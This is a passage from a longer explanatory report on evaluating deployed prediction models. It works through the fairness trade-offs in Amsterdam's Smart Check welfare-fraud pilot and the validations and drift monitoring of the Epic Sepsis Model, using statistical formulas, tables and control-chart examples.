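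The council objected to treating age as a sign of possible fraud and to using personal data without democratic control. It also thought the whole scheme disproportionate, because the algorithm would process every applicant's data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables, but this did not address the objection about proportionality.

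Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. But its distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

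Amsterdam's elected city council had less say in the project than the Participation Council. City council members learned of it in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

### The test without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications submitted between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined those it flagged, with no effect on the applicants. This was close to a silent trial, but used recent applications instead of live ones.

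The city measured fairness by dividing the number of wrong flags in each group by the group's total number of applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for flagged applications, while a false positive rate requires them for unflagged applications too.

By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

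The city also applied the measure to its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing a manual process. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check would therefore have shifted wrongful investigations to different people.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports published four measures of the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

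| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags in the group | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and it was much more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong than a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong. However, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The same results could therefore support either a defence of the model (33.33% and 39.60%) or an attack on it (43.88% and 25.86%).

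The explanation is that the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group that deserved a flag. The share that did not deserve one equals the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, divided by the false positive rate. This is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch applicants, so the base rates were about 60% and 47%. These rates depend on staff judgements, which may be biased. They are also far higher than expected among ordinary applicants, so the table is a poor guide to how many people the model would flag in live use.

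With π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and d for the share of flags that are wrong,

false positive rate = s × π/(1 − π) × d/(1 − d).

The term π/(1 − π) is 1.48 for the non-Dutch group and 0.89 for the Dutch group. If s and d were the same for both, the non-Dutch false positive rate would be 1.67 times the Dutch rate. No threshold or training method can prevent this while the base rates differ and some flags are wrong.

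A developer could give both groups the same false positive rate and the same share of wrong flags, but only by letting sensitivity differ. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 403 did not deserve a flag. At the Dutch false positive rate of 25.86%, the model would wrongly flag 104 of them. For those 104 to make up 39.6% of all flags, as in the Dutch group, the model could correctly flag only 159 of the 597 who deserved it. It would then catch 27% of the non-Dutch applicants who deserved a flag and 44% of the Dutch applicants who did, and Dutch applicants could fairly complain about the difference.

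The city's chosen measure has a similar flaw. If wrong flags had fallen to 13.70% of the non-Dutch group, matching the Dutch group, the model would still have wrongly flagged 137 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, or 34%, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts. This gap would be small among ordinary applicants, because nearly everyone in both groups has nothing wrong.

A model that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several gaps between groups at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it says that narrowing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen a gap on some other measure. But a model cannot close all the gaps unless it makes no mistakes or the groups have equal base rates.

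### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training case counted. Among investigation-worthy applicants, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among applicants whom staff had cleared, they did the reverse. In the standard version of this technique, a case from group g with label y gets the weight

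w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

which removes any overall association between group and label in the weighted data. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 60% and 47%, an investigation-worthy case would count as 0.89 of a case in the first group and 1.14 in the second. The model then gains little from inputs that merely reveal a person's group.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications to investigate. But the share of flags that were wrong differed much more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than non-parents, and after reweighting they fared even worse relative to non-parents. The city did not know this when it approved the pilot because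 it had not checked how the model treated parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that even if the model treated migrants fairly overall, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. As characteristics are combined, the number of groups to check grows quickly, while the number of applicants in each group shrinks.

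There was also reason to doubt that the repair would last. Versluis experimented with models like Rotterdam's and found that small changes in inputs or weights could substantially alter which of 13 typical welfare recipients fared worst. The experiments used synthetic data without verified fraud labels, so they cannot explain Amsterdam's results, but they show that such a balance can shift easily.

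### The pilot with real applicants

Accounts differ on when the pilot took place. Officials had planned to start in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August, while the city's later summary on openresearch.amsterdam gives April–August. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which describes the city's plan for the pilot, gives April–July. April–August is the most likely period, since both city records give an April start and the summary was written after the pilot ended.

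The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application "at the same time", while Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare the model with.

The procedure in the Algorithm Register probably explains the disagreement. Smart Check labelled every application, and an enforcement employee then checked whether each flagged one needed investigation. The rest went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer an application for investigation. Staff reviewed applications after the model had sorted them, so their review was not an independent screening. The register entry describes a plan, so practice may have differed, but it supports the view that the city had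 no parallel screening to use as a comparison.

The pilot's results were disappointing. Investigations increased and were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But it gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports had the pilot's counts by group, so the less favourable account of performance is more credible. That account is still open to doubt, because officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results. Privacy law prevented the city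 from sharing individual records.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and about 98 women (12.2%), making the rate for women 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The same relative gap would be stronger evidence if there were more wrong flags overall. De Koning concluded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, which is a weaker claim than saying that it did.

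Chance is only one possible reason for the reversal. The reweighting may have gone too far, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Staff judgements could also have contributed, since they determined which flags counted as wrong. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, more of the flags on Dutch applicants would be counted as wrong. But the earlier test also relied on staff judgements and showed the opposite bias, so these judgements are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

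### What a score of 0.56 meant

The increase in investigations is easier to explain. A model trained on cases that are mostly positive learns to expect a high share of positives, and its scores will be too high for a population where positives are rare. If π is the base rate in training and π′ the base rate in use, a score p corresponds to a corrected probability p′:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

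If Smart Check was calibrated for a population in which half of the applications deserved investigation, but 7% deserved it in use, an application at the threshold score of 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The score gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, and multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower rate reduces them to 0.096. For 56% of applications at the threshold to deserve investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94.

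The 7% is the share of beneficiaries whom staff flagged, and many of those flags were wrong. If we used the Participation Council's figure of 3% instead, a score of 0.56 would correspond to about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that applications that deserve investigation look the same in training as in use, and that so do those that don't. This is doubtful, because the applications in the training data that didn't deserve investigation had all seemed suspicious to somebody. And the calculation covers only applications right at the threshold, while those with higher scores would have been more likely to deserve investigation. The pilot's investigations found problems about as often as the caseworkers' had, so the average flagged application clearly had a much better than one in eleven chance of deserving investigation.

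Lighthouse Reports considers raising the threshold an easy fix for the excess flags, and the formula supports this. The correction lowers every score without changing how applicants rank, so the city could have chosen how many to investigate. The correction would not have fixed a ranking that placed some groups too high.

### What the pilot could have measured

Without a comparison group, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier periods. But the mix of applicants, the rules and the strictness of investigators may change between periods, and any of these changes could make a model look better or worse than the staff it replaced.

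The simplest remedy would have been to send a random half of the applications to Smart Check and the rest to caseworkers, much as the Los Angeles trial alternated between the algorithm's maps and the analysts'. Investigators would then have judged the flagged applications without knowing whether Smart Check or a caseworker had flagged them.

Another option was for caseworkers and the model to screen every application independently, and for investigators to check any that either flagged. The applications on which the two disagreed would be the informative ones. If caseworkers flagged 112 of the 1,600 applications and the model flagged 150, with 60 in common, the city could compare how often investigators found a problem in the 52 that only caseworkers flagged and in the 90 that only the model flagged. This would make better use of the data, but investigators would check 202 people instead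 of 112, many of them needlessly. Either design would also need random checks of unflagged applications.

Even with a comparison group, the pilot would have had too little data. Wrongful flags are too common for the 3/n rule to help, so the city had to compare rates between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2%, it would have needed about 3,200 women and 3,200 men, four times as many applicants as the pilot had. De Koning wanted another 12 months, which at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to about 5,400 applicants. But the team also wanted to refine the model during that time, and results from different versions cannot simply be added together.

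Stopping criteria set in advance would have settled what to do with the results. The city wanted the pilot to show more effective detection, fewer false positives, less bias and greater transparency, but these goals had no numbers attached. A usable criterion would specify the fairness measure, the groups to compare, the largest acceptable gap and the number of applications needed before making a decision. Choosing these beforehand makes it harder for developers to continue a pilot after bad results or for politicians to stop it because of a bad headline.

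It also limits false alarms. Lighthouse Reports examined eight ways of dividing the applicants, by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. Eight independent tests of a perfectly fair model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one apparent bias.

A criterion must also specify whether the model has to be fair in itself or only fairer than the caseworkers. A model with a 22% gap against women could fail the first standard and pass the second, because the caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women.

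### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city council backed him the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

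According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. That is an odd standard for a pilot, since no number of applications can provide certainty and the caseworkers would not have met the standard either. But there was still a good case for stopping, because the model had not delivered the efficiency that was supposed to justify it, and further testing would have meant more needless investigations of people who could not easily afford a delayed payment.

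The favourable view is that the city tried the system on a limited number of people, saw that it was not working and stopped before the harm could spread. It could stop quickly because it still had caseworkers who could screen applications by hand.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was less satisfied. He pointed out that stopping was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the manual process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this, but she did not consider it an argument for Smart Check.

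Both views are reasonable, because they concern different decisions. The pilot gave the city good reason to stop using this version of the model, but it did not show that caseworkers were fairer, since nobody had compared them with the model on the same applications. Amsterdam had found bias in both but tried to correct it only in the model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

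In a March 2025 interview with journalists, Bodaar ruled out another attempt to assess welfare applicants with AI. The Algorithm Register entry, last updated that September, lists Smart Check as out of use. The national debate has moved on to whether governments should profile citizens at all. In its *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (May 2026), a Dutch state commission (Staatscommissie) examines whether data-driven profiling is compatible with a government's duty to prevent discrimination. This question is closer to the Participation Council's 2022 objection than to anything the pilot measured.

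## Hospital sepsis alerts: monitoring a model as its patients change

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and patients do better when they get antibiotics and fluids early. But sepsis is hard to recognize early because its signs, such as a fast pulse, a fever or confusion, can have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans patients' records around the clock and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. Whereas Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after trying it on a few months of applications, the best-known sepsis software had been on sale for about three years, and was running in hundreds of hospitals, before researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

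### How the Epic Sepsis Model raises an alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that many American hospitals use, and the Epic Sepsis Model comes as part of it. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item from the patient's record, each w is a weight fitted to past cases, and b is a constant. The formula is the same as Smart Check's, but with straight lines in place of curves. The software recalculates p every 15 minutes and reports it as a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such tools at the University of Michigan's hospitals, explained the score in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert at 6 or above,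 and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. If the score is accurate, a threshold that low is defensible, because a 6% chance of developing a deadly condition within six hours is worth a nurse's time.

The weakness was in Epic's label, which counted as sepsis every case that a hospital billed as sepsis and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had in effect taught the software to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, although they sometimes miss it. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor's suspicion could raise the score, and the higher score could then be counted as a correct prediction.

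### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the software on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical signs as well as codes, and discarded scores from after its onset. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 7%.

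Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, so the software ranked the wrong patient higher in about 37% of such pairs. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

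At the threshold of 6, the software raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The software failed to raise an alert in time for the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of all those who had it.

The researchers also examined how often the software flagged sepsis that clinicians had missed. It flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the finding as "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". This is easy to misread because the 7% is 183 out of all 2,552 septic patients, so the share of the clinicians' misses that the software caught must be higher. Staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183, which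 is a more useful figure for a hospital.

### Epic's reply about thresholds

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before use. In a statement included in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one to cut false alarms. Epic also said the software would likely have identified the 183 patients when staff might have missed them.

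The company was right that setting a threshold is a local choice between more missed cases and more false alarms, and 6 was within the range it recommended. But changing the threshold cannot improve an AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. A hospital that raised the threshold above 6 would have had fewer alerts but missed at least the same two thirds of its septic patients, and probably more.

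Epic had a better defence in the definition of sepsis. Singh accepted that the company's analysis was not wrong on its own terms and said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the software did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These traits are fairly typical of large university hospitals. So Epic's figures and Michigan's may both have been accurate for the patients and sepsis labels each used.

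That defence does little to show that the software works as an early warning, though. In 2024, University of Michigan researchers tested it using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests. Its accuracy was then no better than a coin toss, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

### The pause in April 2020

In the spring of 2020, a year before the validation came out, nurses at Michigan's hospital reported more sepsis alerts than they could deal with as it filled with COVID-19 patients. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

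The hospital suspended only the alerts. The rest of the record system kept working, and clinicians could still order blood cultures and antibiotics on their own judgement. Judging by the later validation, most of the septic patients the software flagged were getting timely antibiotics anyway, so the hospital gave up relatively little by turning the alerts off. It turned them back on at some point, since it used the same version for live alerts until replacing it in late 2024.

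Singh and colleagues at four health systems then checked whether the nurses' impression was right. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), they lined up the records of 24 hospitals by the date of each health system's first COVID-19 case and counted alerts, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients in hospital (the census) fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room.

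The study measured alert volume, not accuracy. A hospital full of very sick people should produce more sepsis alerts per patient, and every extra alert might have been correct. The researchers gave this change in the mix of patients as one explanation for the higher share. By their figures, the cancelled operations could explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give 14%, well short of 21%. Alert counts alone cannot show how much of the rest came from sicker patients arriving, from patients already there getting worse, or from the software reacting badly to a disease that did not exist when Epic fitted it.

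The nurses' complaint was valid whichever explanation is correct. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts disrupt work when staff are short. They add that many hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, so the prescribed steps might not have suited a patient with a virus.

### A control chart from the weekly figures

Michigan learned of the problem from its nurses. A control chart might have caught it in the data. The chart plots a measurement over time alongside limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. For a proportion, the usual upper limit is three standard errors ("three sigma") above the average:

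upper limit = p̄ + 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p̄ is the average share in a baseline period when nothing was wrong, and n is the number of patients in the period being checked. The 24-hospital study published enough data to draw the chart, as weekly figures averaged per day. In the eight weeks before the first case, 7,365 alerts over a summed census of 81,548 give a baseline of 9.0%.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share alerted | Upper limit |
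|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| Starting day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Starting day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Starting day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Starting day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| Starting day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 10.1% |
| Starting day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 10.1% |

The highest of the eight baseline weeks was 9.6%, below the chart's limit of 10.0%, so the chart would not have signaled a problem before the pandemic. The rate crosses the limit in the week starting on day 7, when it reaches 10.6%. Staff would have known by day 14, at least a week before Michigan's pause.

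The true limit is wider than this. The formula treats patients as independent, but the same person can stay for weeks and trigger an alert every day, and the 24 pooled hospitals have different shares that change at different times. Over the eight baseline weeks, the shares had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, while the formula predicts 0.28. Using the observed spread would put the limit at about 10.3%, still below 10.6%, although eight weeks of data give only a rough estimate of the spread.

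The pooled chart also had the advantage of covering more patients. The average hospital in the study had about 425 patients before the pandemic and fewer than 300 by the third week. With so few patients, the limit for a single hospital is around 14%. A hospital that followed the average path would have crossed that limit in the week starting on day 14 and known by day 21, perhaps a few days before its nurses forced it to act.

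The share of patients with alerts is a better guide to whether the patients have changed than the number of alerts, which is more useful for tracking nurses' workload. In the week starting on day 7 there were 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than the baseline average of 921. A team that charted only the number would have seen nothing unusual, because the fall in patient numbers offset the rise in the remaining patients' risk.

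### Adding up small changes

A three-sigma chart judges each week separately, so it is slow to notice a small change that lasts. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from week to week. Let z be the week's distance from the baseline in standard errors. The chart starts at zero and updates each week by

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and it raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, is subtracted every week so that ordinary fluctuations cancel out. The maximum keeps a run of good weeks from building up credit that would hide a later rise.

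In the pandemic data, with k at 0.5, C reaches 3.6 in the week starting 14 days before the first case, after three slightly high weeks in a row. It falls to 2.2, rises to 2.8 and then jumps to 7.4 in the week starting on day 7. With h at 4 or 5, the alarm comes in the same week as on the three-sigma chart. With h at 3, it comes three weeks earlier, before any of the hospitals had a COVID-19 patient, and somebody would have spent time investigating a false alarm.

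The choice of h is a trade between delay and false alarms. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed data gives these averages:

| Chart | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a lasting rise of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | about 340 | about 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | about 940 | about 10 |
| Three-sigma chart | about 740 | about 44 |

For a hospital with 425 patients, one standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the last column describes a rise from 9.0% to 10.4%. The three-sigma chart would usually take most of a year to detect this rise, while the CUSUM would take about ten weeks and produce fewer false alarms. Both false-alarm rates seem manageable until a hospital runs many charts. Fifty three-sigma charts, one per ward or model, would produce a false alarm about every 15 weeks.

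### When treatment removes the outcome

Both kinds of chart can also track outcomes, which would bring the hospital closer to measuring accuracy. But treatment after a useful alert can prevent the predicted outcome, just as patrols can deter crime. One such outcome is septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure collapses.

Suppose that software flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would go into septic shock with ordinary care. Doctors give early antibiotics to 80 of the 100, including 32 of the 40, and the drugs prevent shock in half of those 32. The records will show 24 cases of shock, so the software's positive predictive value will look like 24% when it was really 40%. If doctors come to trust the alerts and treat all of a similar 100 patients the following year, it will look like 20%. On a chart of this figure, the software would appear to be getting worse, even though the hospital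 had used it to prevent more shock.

A hospital could underestimate its software's accuracy by tracking shock, but tracking some other outcomes, such as Sepsis-3, could lead it to overestimate. Sepsis-3, the current research definition of sepsis, counts a patient only if organ dysfunction occurs around the time a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert will then be recorded as correct.

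Monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment excludes outcomes that the treatment altered, but it also skews the sample. Doctors mostly treat patients with high scores, so the untreated group consists largely of people at low risk, and its make-up shifts whenever doctors change their habits. Overall accuracy or AUROC in this group can therefore rise or fall without any change in the software.

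Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, proposed monitoring the relation between predicted risk and outcome (calibration) in untreated patients. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome, however many similar patients the doctors treated. The hospital can use a CUSUM to detect when this relation changes. The proposed CUSUM recalculates its alarm limit as patients arrive, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays near a chosen level, 10% in their simulations.

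The method needs at least one of two assumptions. Let Y(0) be the outcome a patient would have with ordinary care, let q be the predicted risk, and let A be 1 for patients who get extra treatment and 0 for the rest. The first assumption, called conditional exchangeability, is that Y(0) is independent of A among patients with the same q. This means that when two patients have equal scores, doctors are no more likely to give extra treatment to the one in greater danger. The hospital can relax the assumption somewhat by also accounting for other recorded facts, such as age, but it is still odd to rely on, because doctors are supposed to notice what the software misses.

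The second assumption lets doctors notice such things, as long as they do so consistently:

E[Y(0) | q] − E[Y(0) | q, A = 0] = h(q) at all times.

The left side is the gap between the true risk at a given score and the risk among untreated patients with that score (the function h is unrelated to the alarm limit). Suppose the true risk at a score of 20% is 20%, but doctors treat the sicker-looking patients, so only 12% of the untreated ones go into shock, a gap of 8 points. If the untreated figure later rises to 17% and the gap has not changed, the true risk has also risen by 5 points, and the hospital can work this out without knowing the size of the gap.

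Neither assumption can be fully tested, because nobody sees what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Feng and colleagues simulated a failure of the second assumption, in which doctors began to rely more on their own observations just as the software's performance changed. The chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. They considered this coincidence unlikely, but in the spring of 2020 patients, treatments and doctors' habits all changed within a few weeks.

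Doctors' trust in the software can also delay detection of its errors. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the software went wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the score, because hardly any of the affected patients went untreated. When the risks shifted equally for low-risk and high-risk patients, trust made little difference.

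A hospital can avoid both assumptions by withholding the alert from a random sample of patients. This gives a clean comparison but is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared monitoring with and without such randomised data and argued that there is no single best procedure. An average measure such as AUROC is easy to explain but slow to reveal a fault, while checks on narrower groups of patients reveal faults sooner but are harder to interpret. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that few prognostic models account for the treatment they lead to, and that the main reporting guideline, TRIPOD+AI, doesn't require developers to discuss the problem.

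### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the regression with many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it, and uses 66 features selected from several hundred possible inputs. Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can retune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

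*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had retuned the software first. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
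|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases as a share of encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Michigan's positive predictive value follows from the other figures, using the formula from the opening section:

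0.60 × 0.041 / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 0.13

Out of 1,000 encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the software flags 25 of them. It also flags 163 of the other 959, so 25 of the 188 patients flagged to staff have sepsis.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, the same specificity would have given it a positive predictive value of about 50%. The thresholds matter even more for a hospital about to install the software. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the software would not have shown the exact share.

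The researchers kept the old version running silently and compared it with the new one on the same patients. The old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and, at 60% sensitivity, a positive predictive value between 0.07 and 0.14. The new version did better at every site and threshold. However, its alerts were live and may have prompted some of the orders that define Sepsis-3, which would make its predictions look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this bias in part. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. As some reassurance, they note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that staff had already been working with alerts from the old version.

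Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the study left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan they were 30% of all sepsis cases. Sixty per cent of the remaining patients would have had a usable warning at that threshold, which is 42% of all Michigan's septic patients. Some of those left out were probably so ill on arrival that staff did not need an alert. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

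*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, before anyone there could see its scores. This timing avoided the problem with orders. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to count cases. The researchers also calculated the AUROC for each week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. Because alerts could not yet affect treatment, the weekly values give them a baseline for later control charts.

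They then repeated the test in which the first version had done no better than chance. When they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a common early test for sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Excluding scores recorded after an antibiotic or culture order made no difference. At the four health systems in the other study, counting only the time before any of these orders lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. So the second version seems to detect sepsis before clinicians act, though how much its score depends on clinicians already suspecting sepsis varies by hospital.

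### Counting patients or counting predictions

The figures above mostly use one score per patient, usually the highest of the stay. Nurses, however, see 96 scores a day for each patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the results both ways in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the second version was running silently. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them.

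| | One result per patient | One result per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

For a patient with sepsis, the first method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset. It ignores any alert from earlier in the stay, although staff would have had to respond to it. For a patient without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays were short, a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm. Both features make the software look better than it is. The second method goes through each stay hour by hour, takes the highest score of the previous two hours and checks whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

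The AUROC of 0.62 is lower than other researchers have found. At the four health systems, the AUROC for individual predictions was between 0.75 and 0.86 over a four-hour horizon, and at Mass General Brigham it was 0.84 over eight hours. Tufts used Epic's general version without retuning it, which probably explains part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common, did not raise the software's score. Their positive predictive value is not unusually low, since the four health systems had only 2% to 4% over four hours.

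The usual response to so many false alerts is to mute further alerts for a time after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, though most of those remaining were still false. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered a false alert earlier in their stay, and the mute that followed could block alerts when they would have been useful. Hospitals that plan to mute alerts should include the muting rule in the silent trial, because it changes which alerts reach the staff.

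## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: when staff overrule a score

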